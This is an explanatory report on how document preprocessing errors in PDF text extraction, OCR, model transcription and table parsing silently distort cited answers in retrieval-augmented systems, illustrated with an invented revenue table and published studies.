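# How document preprocessing failures silently corrupt grounded answers in retrieval-augmented systems

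## From a document to a cited answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a collection of documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. Organisations use it for material outside the model's training data, such as contracts, policies and financial reports. The result is usually a grounded answer, meaning one that the system presents as based on the fetched passages, often with citations. OpenAI's Retrieval interface and Google's File Search provide a searchable document store as a ready-made service.

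The passages usually come from preprocessed copies of the documents. Before anyone asks a question, other software converts each file to text, rebuilds its tables and cuts the result into pieces. Experiments show that answers become less accurate when the conversion is imperfect.

The example throughout is a page from a fictional company's annual report. The page contains a single table.

Revenue by segment, thousands of euros

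| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps | 4,210 | 3,960 |
| Valves | 1,840 | 1,480 |

Suppose someone asks what valves earned in 2025. The correct answer is 1.84 million euros. A person finds it by combining the row label on the left, the year at the top, the digits in the cell where they meet, and the unit in the title. Software has to preserve all four through every step below. Later sections reuse the page with one kind of damage at a time.

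### What a PDF contains

Much of the difficulty starts with the file format. Adobe developed PDF in the 1990s so that a document would look the same on every machine, and based it on PostScript, a language for driving laser printers. *Brief Overview of the Portable Document Format (PDF)* (Allison, 2022) examines a one-page file that reads "Hello World!". To draw the H, the file sets a position on the page, selects a font and writes a character code, which in this file is the code for an exclamation mark. A separate table maps that code to the letter H. Software needs the table to recover the text, but the page can display correctly without it.

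Nothing in the file connects one run of characters to the next. A run may hold only part of a word, the runs may be stored in any order, and some programs leave out the spaces and move the drawing position to the right instead. Unlike tagged formats such as HTML, a PDF stores only instructions for placing characters and lines (Adhikari, 2024). The format's graphical model also has no tables, according to the *FAQ* on AI from the PDF Association, which develops standards for the format. The file for the invented page would hold "Valves" at one pair of coordinates and "1,840" at another, perhaps with some ruling lines. The only thing that links 1,840 to 2025 is that both are about the same distance from the left edge.

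A Tagged PDF also has a structure layer that marks headings, paragraphs, tables and the logical reading order. *PDF Techniques for WCAG 2.0*, an accessibility guide from the web standards body W3C, describes this layer as separate from the visible content, with pointers between the two. But tags are optional. When a program makes a PDF through a printer driver, the driver may receive only drawing commands, so the file contains none of the program's information about headings or tables. Doubrov (2026) adds in *Is PDF a problem for AI?* that existing tags can be incomplete or wrong.

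A scanned page may contain only a picture, with no text characters. Some scanners run optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts text from an image, and place the result in an invisible layer over the picture. Someone who then selects a sentence on the page is selecting the OCR output rather than the printed words.

### From file to text

The parser converts the file into text with some markup. Parsers differ a good deal, so it helps to follow one closely. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a production system that handles ordinary text pages with explicit rules and no learned model.

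If images take up more than 80% of a page's area, the system sends the page to an OCR model. Otherwise it reads the characters directly. It treats the most common font size in the document as body text and anything at least 1.12 times as large as a heading. If text in the page margins recurs on more than half the pages, the system treats it as a running header or footer and drops it. The comparison ignores differences in digits, so "Page 3" and "Page 7" count as the same text. This rule removes clutter, but it would also remove "all amounts in thousands of euros" if a company printed that line at the top of every page.

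The parser also has to set a reading order, the sequence of the text blocks. Ali and colleagues sort blocks from top to bottom and then from left to right, with an option to separate columns first, and join them into one long string. The string has tags for pages, headings, tables and figures, but not for a block's exact position on the page. *A Task-Centric Survey of Long-Document Visual Question Answering* (2026) lists layout, table structure and the links between text and images among the things that such flattening may lose.

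Tables need a procedure of their own. The system looks for ruling lines and can also look for words that line up: it groups words into rows, groups the rows into columns by horizontal position, and rejects ordinary prose that happens to stand side by side. Then it writes the table out as text, with vertical bars between the cells. If everything goes well, the invented table becomes this:

```
Revenue by segment, thousands of euros
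|        | 2025  | 2024  |
|--------|-------|-------|
| Pumps  | 4,210 | 3,960 |
| Valves | 1,840 | 1,480 |
```

In *ParseBench*, a test set for parsers, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026) report that later software in the production systems they have seen mostly treats such a table as a collection of records. Each record holds one row's values, keyed by the column headers. The record for valves pairs 2025 with 1,840 and 2024 with 1,480. If the two headers are swapped, every record changes, but the table looks as tidy as before.

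Even a parser that makes no mistakes loses information. Markdown, the light markup in the example above, cannot represent merged cells. Plain text loses more. In an example from the PDF Association, a 2 with a superscript 2 comes out as 22. Strikethrough in a PDF is a line drawn across the characters, so a parser that collects only characters keeps a crossed-out number with no sign that it was crossed out. Ali and colleagues replaced each figure on a text page with a machine-written caption, so a table pasted in as a small image keeps only the information that the caption includes. An older file-search tool from OpenAI did not parse images inside documents, including images of charts and tables.

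A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can replace most of these rules by transcribing a picture of the page. The choice of parser matters because, according to Doubrov, two systems given the same PDF may effectively process different documents.

### From text to answer

Next, the system cuts the text into chunks, which it stores, searches and passes to the model as units. By default, OpenAI's service makes chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), each sharing 400 tokens with the next. Ali and colleagues instead cut along the document's own headings, keep each table whole and start each chunk with brief context. Without that context, a chunk contains only the text between its two cuts, so a title just above the first cut is missing from the chunk, and nothing in the chunk shows that it is missing.

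The index makes the chunks searchable. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Many systems also keep a keyword index. Once the chunks are indexed, a text-based system can answer without the original file. Google's File Search, for example, deletes the raw upload after 48 hours and keeps the processed data until the developer removes it. After the deletion, the service that finds the passages no longer has the original, though the developer presumably still has a copy.

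When a question arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector too and ranks the chunks by how close their vectors are to it. In OpenAI's example, the best match for "When did we go to the moon?" is a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969, which shares no keywords with the question. OpenAI's service returns at most ten results unless the developer asks for more, each with a score and file name, and it can combine closeness of meaning with ordinary word matching. Some pipelines add a reranking step. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built one in which a separate language model reorders the results before the best are passed on. Chunks that aren't passed on play no part in the answer, even if they contradict the ones that are.

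In the generation step, the language model receives the question and the selected chunks and writes a reply. For the invented page, it must find the record for valves, take the value under 2025 and multiply it by a thousand, the unit given in the title. In a text-only system, the chunks are all the evidence the model gets. But when a developer sends a PDF directly to Anthropic's Claude, the service supplies an image of each page alongside the extracted text, so the model may receive both a misread figure and the original.

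The last step attaches citations to the answer. In the feature described in Anthropic's *Citations* guide, software extracts the text of a PDF, splits it into sentences and returns the supporting sentences with page numbers. The quoted words therefore come from the extracted text, while the page number refers to the original PDF. The feature cannot cite images or scans that have no extractable text. Google's citations give a file name and, for documents with pages, can also give a page number. A reader who checks the answer against the quotation is only comparing the model's output with the parser's. To check either against the document, the reader must open the cited page. For this reason, the PDF Association advises systems to keep track of source pages, even though it warns against processing each page in isolation.

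### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure stops the process or reports an error, so somebody can notice it. Password protection is the clearest example. A parser without the password extracts no text, and Anthropic's *PDF support* guide excludes such files. A file may also exceed a size limit, which is 512 megabytes for OpenAI's service. An operator who reads the error message can look for the password or split the file. But if nobody reads the message and a bulk import skips the file and continues, the file will be missing from the collection, and people who later query the collection will have no way to tell.

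A silent failure is an error that raises no alarm and leaves an output that looks normal. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) describes cases where "the pipeline reports success, the text looks complete", and the answer is fluent but wrong, with no outage or empty field. In the paper's example, converters keep the words of a policy document but drop the red type or highlighting that its author used to mark certain requirements.

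Suppose the parser writes 1,480 where the page has 1,840. The table still has two rows and two columns, and every figure is a plausible revenue. The system replies that valve revenue was 1.48 million euros in 2025 and cites the right page of the right report. Even a reader who knows the figure is wrong can't tell from the answer whether the parser swapped two digits or the system used the 2024 figure, which is also 1,480.

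Some failures fall between obvious and silent. Allison shows a conference paper that is easy to read on screen but whose text cannot be recovered properly because the mappings from codes to letters are missing. The common extraction program pdftotext produced text that no search system could use. Anyone who looked at that text would see the problem at once, but in a pipeline that handles thousands of files, quite possibly nobody looks, and the failure then goes unnoticed.

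### Three questions about one answer

It is easy to run together three questions about the reply "1.84 million euros".

If the invented company's report overstated its revenue from valves, even a flawless pipeline will repeat the overstatement. Leung and colleagues leave faults in the document collection out of their catalogue of RAG errors, which seems reasonable because better parsing or retrieval would not correct a false report.

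Extraction fidelity is how closely the extracted text matches the document. Zhang and colleagues set a demanding standard for it, which they call content faithfulness. The parsed output should preserve "all and only" the content of the source, in the correct reading order. Ali and colleagues measure fidelity separately from retrievability, which is whether a search finds the right chunk. This separation is useful because a search can easily find a chunk that contains a wrong figure.

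An answer is grounded if it matches the extracted text. A model that receives 1,840 and writes 1.94 million fails this test. But a groundedness check compares the answer with the chunks, not with the original page, so an answer of 1.48 million taken from the damaged table passes.

None of these determines the others. A preprocessing error can even make an answer true, for example when a misread digit happens to correct a misprint in the document.

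From here on, this report is about extraction fidelity, which is easy to overlook. Leung and colleagues classify errors by the stage that caused them, from chunking through retrieval and reranking to generation, but they have no class for parsing, which comes before all of these. The important comparison is between the page and the chunk that reaches the model, because a chunk can contain the correct figure, 1,840, without the table title that gives its unit.

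A parser's output is correct if it matches the page as a person would see it. A PDF can contain text that readers can't see because it lies off the edge of the page, has the same colour as the background or sits under an image. A parser that extracts this text makes an error by that standard, even though it reproduces the file accurately.

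## Errors in reading text and page layout

Parsers can get text from a page in three ways. They can copy the characters stored in the file (its embedded text layer), find the blocks of text in an image of the page and run OCR on each, or have a vision-language model transcribe the image. Many products combine these methods. Each method tends to produce different errors, some much harder to notice than others.

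### Stored text and OCR

With a text layer, the software doesn't have to recognise characters. If the file maps its codes to characters correctly, 1,840 comes out as 1,840 every time. If the map is missing, as in the conference paper that Allison examined, the output is usually gibberish. A single wrong entry in the map would be worse, because every 8 might come out as a 3 and the numbers would still look fine.

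Copying only the characters also drops formatting such as strikethrough and superscripts. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes a score for preserving such formatting, as well as headings, formulas and code. Docling, an open-source parser, scored 1.0% and Amazon's Textract scored 3.7%. The best score was 85.2%, for a product that Zhang and colleagues develop.

In an OCR pipeline, a layout detector draws boxes around the blocks of text, a recogniser reads each box, and other software puts the boxes in order. The recogniser may confuse similar shapes, such as 6 and 8, or "rn" and "m". Such an error usually leaves a word misspelled, but it turns one number into another.

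Such mistakes are rare on clean English pages. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words on the page. Tesseract, a long-established OCR program, had a rate of 0.31% in English but 40.10% in Korean, so a good result in one language doesn't guarantee a good result in another.

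Layout errors affect more text at once. If the detector misses a line, the recogniser never reads it, and the parser may join the text on either side as though it were continuous. On the invented page, the missing line might be the title, which would leave a table that looks intact but has no unit. If the detector draws one box around two columns, the recogniser reads straight across both, and each line of output contains part of one sentence followed by part of another. A person would notice this within a few words because the grammar keeps breaking, but a phrase of two or three words that spans the two columns can look normal.

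### Transcripts written by a model

A vision-language model transcribes a page one token at a time, and each token depends on both the image and the text so far. This helps with a smudged word, because the preceding text narrows down what the word could be. But the model can also write a likely word in place of the one on the page.

Lee and colleagues tested for this with deliberately misspelled pages, where a faithful transcript would keep the misspellings. They took web text in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters and rendered the result as 1,455 sharp, legible pages. In some words they shuffled the inner letters, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". In others they put in similar-looking or random letters.

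On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate of two conventional OCR programs by at most 0.72 percentage points. They raised the rate of vision-language models built for OCR by 0.1 to 3.4 points. Most general-purpose models had increases in a similar range, but InternVL3.5-4B's was 6.9 points and Gemini 3 Flash's was at most 0.23.

Only some of the extra errors are corrections. The OCR model olmOCR-2 got 4.81% of the shuffled words wrong, and in 58.63% of those errors, or about 2.8% of the shuffled words, it wrote the original word. Lee and colleagues describe the 58.63% as a share of all altered words, but that can't be right if the model read more than 95% of them correctly. The two conventional programs and Gemini 3 Flash never restored a word.

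Shuffling some words on a page also made models misread more of the words left unchanged. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.40% of words on the original pages, but 2.93% of the unchanged words on pages with shuffled words, about seven times as many. A test on clean pages would not reveal this problem. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both misread 0.35% of words on the original pages, but next to shuffled words they misread 0.41% and 2.18% of the unchanged words, respectively.

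To find out where the corrections came from, the researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored 4.9% of the shuffled words and 6.0% of those with similar-looking letters. It restored none of the words made of random letters, which don't resemble any real word. It restored 10% of shuffled six-letter words and none with eight letters or more.

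Whether the model restores an altered word seems to depend on how similar its internal activity is for the altered word and the original. When the researchers compared the two, 19 of the 20 shuffled words that the model restored were in the quarter of cases with the most similar activity. The model gave the altered words more attention than the originals in both its early and late layers, so inattention doesn't explain the restorations.

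Some of the other wrong answers were words from elsewhere on the page. In a news article about robocalls, the model read an altered form of "coverage" as "robocalls". This kind of substitution may be a greater worry for financial reports than spelling correction, because a number has no correct spelling for a model to restore. On the invented page, for example, a model could replace 1,840 with 1,480, the other figure for valves. The study altered no numbers, so it gives no error rate for them.

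Telling the model not to correct anything helped only partly. Shuffling words raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate by 2.04 percentage points without that instruction and by 1.07 points with it, but the error rate on unaltered pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66% with the instruction. Using a larger model didn't reliably help either. In both Qwen families that the researchers tested at several sizes, the 2-billion-parameter version was less affected than the larger ones.

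Other researchers have used similar tests. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports that multimodal models often fail on words that look plausible but mean nothing. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) tests models on printed editions of ancient Greek. One test scrambles the order of words and another scrambles the letters within words, which separates a model's reliance on syntax from its reliance on spelling.

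These misspellings are all artificial, and real documents have other problems. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 systems on 175 pages from a microfilm archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship. They used the character error rate, which works like the word error rate but counts characters. Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had a median rate of 1.72% per page, compared with 5.74% for docTR, the best conventional program. But Qwen's average rate was higher, at 11.17% compared with 10.23% for docTR, because it failed badly on some pages.

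The researchers then examined the transcripts. Models added names to lists of people, even when the list was clear. They replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another, mostly where the page was easy to read. Where the film was unreadable, most models wrote plausible words, despite instructions in the prompt to mark such places as illegible. Different models wrote different words for the same patch, which suggests that the words didn't come from the image. Models also corrected spelling inconsistently. For example, one model corrected "avejas" but kept "permamentes".

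An extra name is a serious error in an archive that matters for human rights investigations, but it barely changes the character error rate. Gardella and colleagues give examples but no counts, so it is unclear how common these errors are.

Models also leave text out. In the Uruguayan study, some transcripts skipped the beginning, middle or end of a page. Others repeated text endlessly, often where the page had a long row of dots. Lee and colleagues excluded repetitive, empty and other failed outputs before calculating error rates, so their figures cover only the pages that a model processed successfully. The exclusion hardly affects the English results, where the worst model failed on 48 of 2,000 pages, but in Chinese the small model Gemma4-E2B failed on 29.6%.

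Some errors depend on the language or script. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists missing diacritics, characters from the wrong writing system and right-to-left text in the wrong order. A missing diacritic can be hard to spot when the result is another real word. Without its two dots, the German word "schön" (beautiful) becomes "schon" (already).

### Which errors are visible

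The invented page shows how much the visibility of an error depends on where it falls.

| Damage | What the parser returns | What someone reading only the output would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Broken character map | "5HYHQXH" for "Revenue" | Obvious nonsense |
| Confused character in a word | "Va1ves" | A misspelling, on a careful reading |
| Confused character in a number | 1,340 for 1,840 | Nothing |
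| Skipped line | The table without its title | Perhaps that the unit is missing |
| Truncated output | A table that ends after pumps | Nothing, since a company may have one segment |
| Repetition | The valves row, hundreds of times | Obvious nonsense |
| Lost strikethrough | A crossed-out 1,790 beside 1,840 | Two figures, with no sign of which is current |
| Invented text | A third row, for seals | Nothing |

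A spelling checker would catch some of the damage to words, but not a wrong number or a missing row. An attacker can also exploit differences between what people see on a page and what parsers extract from it.

Zhang and colleagues try to catch these errors by comparing each parser's output with a human-checked transcript. They use rules to detect missing text, invented text and text in the wrong order. The best of the 14 parsers scored 90.0% and the worst 66.9%. Each score is an average over many small rules, so 90% doesn't mean that nine pages in ten were perfect.

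One of the rules counts how often each digit appears, which is a good way to catch a 6 that has become an 8. It would miss 1,840 misread as 1,480, because the two numbers contain the same digits. The benchmark also compares whole words, which should catch the swap. But all of these rules need a correct transcript, which an operator with thousands of new files doesn't have.

### An audit that needs no transcript

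Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Document Parsers Break?*, propose an audit that avoids this requirement. Their method, ProSA, runs a parser on a page, adds a mark to the page image, runs the parser again and compares the two outputs. The marks imitate, for example, creases, stamps and erasures. The main experiment used 1,000 pages from two public collections and two parsers, MinerU and PP-StructureV3, which both detect the layout and then recognise the text. Testing each page with 29 types of mark gave 29,000 comparisons per parser.

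The central measure is the block-level structural loss rate. A block here is any element that the parser reports with a position, a category and some text. For each block in the clean output, the method finds the block in the new output whose box overlaps it most. The original block survives if it passes two tests:

- The overlap between the two boxes is at least 0.1 of the total area they cover together.
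- The longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both texts is at least half as long as the longer text.

The loss rate is then the share of blocks that don't survive:

$$\text{loss rate} = \frac{\text{blocks in the clean output that fail either test}}{\text{all blocks in the clean output}}$$

Suppose the clean output for the invented page has two blocks, the title and the table. If a crease makes the parser drop the title, the loss rate is 1/2. If the crease turns 1,840 into 1,480, almost all of the table's characters are unchanged, so the loss rate is 0. The measure is designed to detect lost or garbled blocks, so it will miss a wrong digit in a long one.

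The area a mark covers was a poor predictor of character errors. Across the 29 types of mark, area accounted for 38% of the variation in these errors on MinerU and 11% on PP-StructureV3, while the loss rate accounted for 73% and 92%. Some of the agreement between the loss rate and character errors is built in, because both come from comparing the same two outputs.

A question-answering test gives more independent evidence. Chen and colleagues used a language model to write 975 questions about 349 of the pages, each with a short answer that appeared word for word in both parsers' clean output. A language model then answered the questions from the parsed text of four versions of each page: one clean, one with a small erasure, one with a structural probe (a mark of almost the same area as the small erasure, placed to interfere with the layout), and one with a large erasure. In the table, "exact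 match" is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, and "missing" is the percentage of questions whose answer was no longer in the parsed text.

| Version of the page | Area covered | MinerU, exact match | MinerU, missing | PP-StructureV3, exact match | PP-StructureV3, missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 63.5 | 0.0 | 63.6 | 0.0 |
| Area-matched erasure | 0.10% | 63.1 | 1.1 | 63.1 | 2.3 |
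| Structural probe | 0.11% | 56.2 | 13.7 | 58.1 | 12.2 |
| Large erasure | 16.61% | 38.8 | 36.8 | 38.4 | 39.6 |

Both small marks cover about a thousandth of the page. On MinerU, the erasure lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while the structural probe lowered it by 7.3. When two other language models were given the same questions, the difference between the two marks' effects was similar, ranging from 4.6 to 7.5 points.

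Retrieval also got worse. Keyword search over MinerU's output returned the answer in the top five chunks for 94.6% of questions on clean pages, 93.8% after the small erasure and 81.0% after the structural probe. The search covered only chunks from the same page, so the losses came from damage to the text, not from competition with other documents.

It's less clear how many of these failures were silent. The model was instructed to report when the text held no answer, and exact match counts such a report as wrong. The 7.3-point drop could therefore include many cases where the model reported that the answer was missing instead of giving a false one.

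Chen and colleagues also tested whether the loss rate could help an operator who can recheck only a tenth of the pages. They ranked the 349 pages with structural probes by loss rate, restored the clean text of the top 35 and measured what fraction of the lost accuracy this recovered. It was .352 on MinerU and .648 on PP-StructureV3, or roughly 2.6 and 3.6 percentage points. Ranking by the area of the mark recovered only .042 and .037. On MinerU, that was worse than choosing pages at random, which recovered .104.

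Calculating the loss rate requires a clean parse for comparison. An operator who has only a creased scan can't calculate it, and one who also has a clean scan would use that instead. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for audits after parsing and for regression tests, which check whether a system has got worse. They also tried ranking pages by the share of blocks that the mark touches, which doesn't require a second parse. This ranking recovered .241 of the lost accuracy on PP-StructureV3 but did no better than chance on MinerU.

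A smaller experiment applied the audit to PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a vision-language parser that reports the position of each block. It covered 80 pages and 221 questions. The structural probe raised the loss rate by .056 more than the erasure did, with a 95% confidence interval from .021 to .100. The effects on missing answers and retrieval were in the same direction but small, from .009 to .023, and their confidence intervals all included zero. The sample is too small to show whether the parser is more robust or the harm went undetected, and Chen and colleagues don't use the results to rank the parsers.

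ProSA is useful for measuring how easily a parser's output changes, but its main limit is that it treats the clean parse as the truth. If a parser reads 1,840 as 1,480 both before and after the mark, the audit finds no loss. The question-answering test has a similar gap. It used only questions whose answers appeared in both clean outputs, so a passage that either parser had already misread could not supply an answer.

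### A calculation from the wrong passage

A case from DocSem, a 2026 competition in document question answering, shows how a layout error can lead to a confident answer about something else. Each task gave a question and a PDF containing only page images. A system had to return a number and the printed identifier of the passage that supported it. Godara and Gupta's entry, described in *Evidence First, Arithmetic Second* (2026), used Tesseract to read the pages, software to select a passage and a language model to turn the passage into a calculation.

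One question concerned the spread of a virus. The page contained a story about a virus infection, with its identifier printed on a badge. Tesseract and the software that grouped its output lines merged the story into a block headed "Purpose and reading note" and lost the identifier. The selection step then shortlisted three passages, none of which was the virus story, and the system solved a problem about potted flowers instead.

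Better arithmetic could not have fixed this, because the calculation step never received the story. Two later passes revised suspicious answers, but neither repeated the passage selection. After those passes, 207 of the 1,730 answers differed from the first run.

The entry got both the number and the identifier right in 8.61% of the test tasks. An earlier version scored 92.17% for answers alone on simpler documents, but the models, settings and scoring also differed, so page reading may not explain the gap. Godara and Gupta didn't count how often passages merged. The virus story is one case they found when they inspected the first 120 test files.

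### Two older cases

In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that a Xerox machine had changed the numbers on construction plans. Three rooms of different sizes were labelled with the same size, according to Infopackets' *Flaw Results In Xerox Scanners Making Costly Errors*. The wrong numbers were in the scanned image itself, so OCR wasn't the cause. Boing Boing's *Some copiers randomly change the numbers on documents* (2013) attributes the fault to software that compressed images by recognising the letters and digits in them. Kriesel suspected JBIG2, a compression method that can replace one part of an image with a similar-looking part, according to P4P Hotel's *researcher finds some copiers can alter scanned numbers*.

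Xerox at first said that the problem arose only if users changed the compression and quality settings, and it promised a software patch, according to HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel*. Kriesel then reproduced the fault on the factory settings, as Slashdot's *Xerox Confirms To David Kriesel Number Mangling Occuring On Factory Settings* reports. Even a perfect parser would have copied the wrong number, and its output would have matched the stored scan, so the error could be found only by checking the paper original.

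The other case concerns "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that appeared in about two dozen scientific papers. A Russian chemist noticed it in 2022. Retraction Watch (2025) reports a possible explanation from Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud. In a two-column article from 1959, "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Magazinov speculated that software had joined the words by reading across the columns, and that an AI model might later have reproduced the phrase.

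Readers of the Retraction Watch article passed on a rival explanation, that the phrase could be a mistranslation of the real technique "scanning electron microscopy". The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, conclude that both errors happened independently. They found merged columns in scans of two papers from the 1950s, and the phrase in the English captions and abstracts of Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019.

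The translation error seems the better explanation for those Iranian papers. It accounts for where they came from, and they appeared before the release of GPT-3, the earliest model in which Snoswell and colleagues found the phrase. When they gave GPT-3 snippets of the original papers to complete, it consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. This supports the idea that language models helped spread the phrase in the 2020s, but it doesn't show where the models got it. The researchers think the most likely source is Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, which could have included the faulty scans, the mistranslated papers or both.

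Whatever its origin, the phrase sounded technical enough to get past reviewers and editors at several journals. When it appeared in a paper about cellulose made by bacteria, Elsevier initially defended it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

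## Errors in extracting tables

A parser can read every character in a table correctly and still get the table wrong. On the invented page, 1,840 gets its meaning from its row label, its column header and the unit in the title. If the parser breaks the link between the number and any of these, the same number means something else.

### What a cell depends on

In financial reports, merged cells and indentation often show that one header belongs under another, as *Cost-Effective Numerical QA over Semi-Structured Table* (2026) explains. A column's full label may then be a path of headers, such as "2018" followed by "Year Ended Dec 31". Row labels can be nested too. If a report lists "Consulting revenue" under each of two divisions and the parser drops the division names, only the order of the two rows shows which division each belongs to.

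Statistical tables put part of their meaning in footnotes. A number in brackets may be a standard deviation or a percentage, and a reader needs the header or a footnote to know which. An asterisk often marks a statistically significant result, so a parser that drops the asterisks makes significant results look non-significant without changing a single number. *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (Böschen, 2026) describes a program that collects test results from scientific papers. The program can't recover captions or footnotes from PDF files, so it can't precisely decode brackets and asterisks in those files.

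### From page to table

The parser first has to find the table and draw a boundary around it. A boundary that is too tight may cut off the title, the last row or the column of labels. Without its title, the invented example table appears to show that valves earned 1,840 euros.

*Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (2026) shows that table extraction depends heavily on correct table boundaries. GROBID, a program that extracts text from scientific papers, had an F1 score for finding tables as low as 0.157. This score penalises both missed tables and false finds. When a separate layout model supplied the boundaries, the score rose to between 0.926 and 0.975. The scores for table structure also rose, even though the component that reads tables was unchanged.

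A parser can also merge two separate tables into one. The second table's header becomes an ordinary row, and every value below it falls under the first table's headers. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark that grades parser errors by severity, includes this case.

Next, the parser divides the region into rows and columns, though some parsers skip this step. *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering* (El Bachyr, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-source parsers on financial reports. Three of them have no table extraction and return a table as ordinary text. If such a parser read the invented table column by column, it would return "Pumps Valves 4,210 1,840 3,960 1,480". That text would not show which numbers belong to valves, so a model could match them wrongly.

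Parsers that do build a grid may misplace a column boundary, which can fuse two cells or split one. *TEN* (Mehrotra, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes rules to detect both: a cell that contains "102, 205" probably holds two values, and "12" next to "345" was probably 12,345. Rows can also fuse, which leaves two values in every cell. These mistakes produce odd-looking cells, but an error that moves values sideways may not. If the parser overlooks an empty cell, the later values in that row move one column to the left. If it then adds a blank at the end to correct the row's length, the grid looks complete.

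A model can extract the same table differently on each attempt, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make its output repeatable. For this reason, *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a question-answering system for financial documents, extracts each table up to three times.

Merged cells cause trouble because one header has to apply to several columns. They are common. In *PubTables-v2* (2025), a large collection of tables, 80% of the long and wide tables and 45% of the tables in the single-page collection have at least one cell that spans several rows or columns. Suppose the invented company adds operating profit to its table, with one header over each pair of years.

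```
              Revenue        Operating profit
           2025     2024      2025     2024
Pumps     4,210    3,960       505      470
Valves    1,840    1,480       210      160
```

"Revenue" covers two columns here. *ParseBench-2* describes what happens when a parser treats such a header as covering only one: the cells after it move left. The table then looks like this:

```
|        | Revenue | Operating profit |      |      |
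|--------|---------|------------------|------|------|
|        | 2025    | 2024             | 2025 | 2024 |
| Pumps  | 4,210   | 3,960            | 505  | 470  |
| Valves | 1,840   | 1,480            | 210  | 160  |
```

Someone who asks for the operating profit from valves in 2024 may now get 1.48 million euros instead of 160,000. A question about revenue in 2025 still gets the right answer, so a spot check of the first column would miss the error.

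The parser also has to decide which rows are headers and attach them to the values below. In the damaged table above, software that builds records from the top row alone would treat the years as data, so its first record would list 2025 as the revenue. *AutoPK* (2025), a system for tables about how the body absorbs and clears drugs, avoids this by copying merged headers across their full span and joining the header rows into one. In the table above, this would give labels such as "Revenue 2025" and "Revenue 2024". In the *AutoPK* dataset, 26% of the tables had several header rows.

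Some tables continue on another page or in the next column of text, so the parser must join the parts. The longest table in *PubTables-v2* has 579 rows. A continuation page may not repeat the headers, so if the parser treats the continuation as a new table, its rows have no column labels. If the parser joins the parts but counts a different number of columns on each page, the later values end up under the wrong headers.

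Very large tables can also exceed what a model can process at once. Xiao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Correction*, split 51 large tables into smaller images before parsing. Cuts at fixed positions gave slightly worse results than no cuts, probably because some of them went through cells. Cuts that a model placed at gaps in the table improved the results.

Finally, the parser writes the grid out as markup. Markdown matches cells to columns only by their position in the line, so one header can't span two columns. It also allows only one header row. HTML can express the merged header as `<th colspan="2">Revenue</th>`, and LaTeX as `\multicolumn{2}{c}{Revenue}`. Even a parser that has parsed the page perfectly has to represent "Revenue" some other way in Markdown.

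The parser can put the word above only the first of the two columns, which leaves 1,480 without that part of its label, or copy it above both. Böschen's program puts it above only the first unless the user asks for copies. Even then, by default, it does not copy merged cells that contain numerical results. A copied result could look like two separate findings, whereas a copied header only repeats a label. HTML and LaTeX let a cell span both columns, so the parser does not have to choose, provided that it writes the span correctly.

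### Two headers change places

Xiao and colleagues collected 916 difficult tables, of which 307 show structural errors. Merged cells account for 105 of these. In another 54, the parser kept nearly all the content but put it in the wrong row, column or cell. The researchers chose these tables because parsers fail on them, so the counts don't show how often each error occurs in ordinary documents.

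The smallest misplacement on the invented page is a swap of the two years.

```
Revenue by segment, thousands of euros
|        | 2024  | 2025  |
|--------|-------|-------|
| Pumps  | 4,210 | 3,960 |
| Valves | 1,840 | 1,480 |
```

The record for valves now lists 1,480 for 2025. A system that correctly reads this table and applies the unit will answer that valves earned 1.48 million euros that year, but the true figure is 1.84 million.

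The table contains the same four revenues and two years before and after the swap, so counting the page's words or digits doesn't reveal the error. Checking a row of totals wouldn't reveal it either, because the columns add up to 6,050 and 5,440 in both versions. The order of the headers isn't suspicious, since many companies print the older year first.

The swap also turns 24% growth in valve revenue into a 20% decline, and makes pump revenue appear to fall too. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), a benchmark built from financial documents, warns about such answers, which can be fluent and still reverse what an investor should conclude.

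A misread digit is easier to detect. *FinCriticalED* (2025), a test of text recognition on financial documents, gives the example of a model that wrote 21,829,000 for 21,429,000. Someone who searches the page for the wrong number will probably not find it. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that automates this search by comparing every number a model reads from a table image with the characters stored for that page. Chauhan points out that the check can't catch a wrong value that appears elsewhere on the page. A search for 1,480 succeeds because that number appears under 2024.

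A second model may not catch the error either. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), a model that reviewed extracted data missed two swapped columns.

### Wrong cells in tests with professional documents

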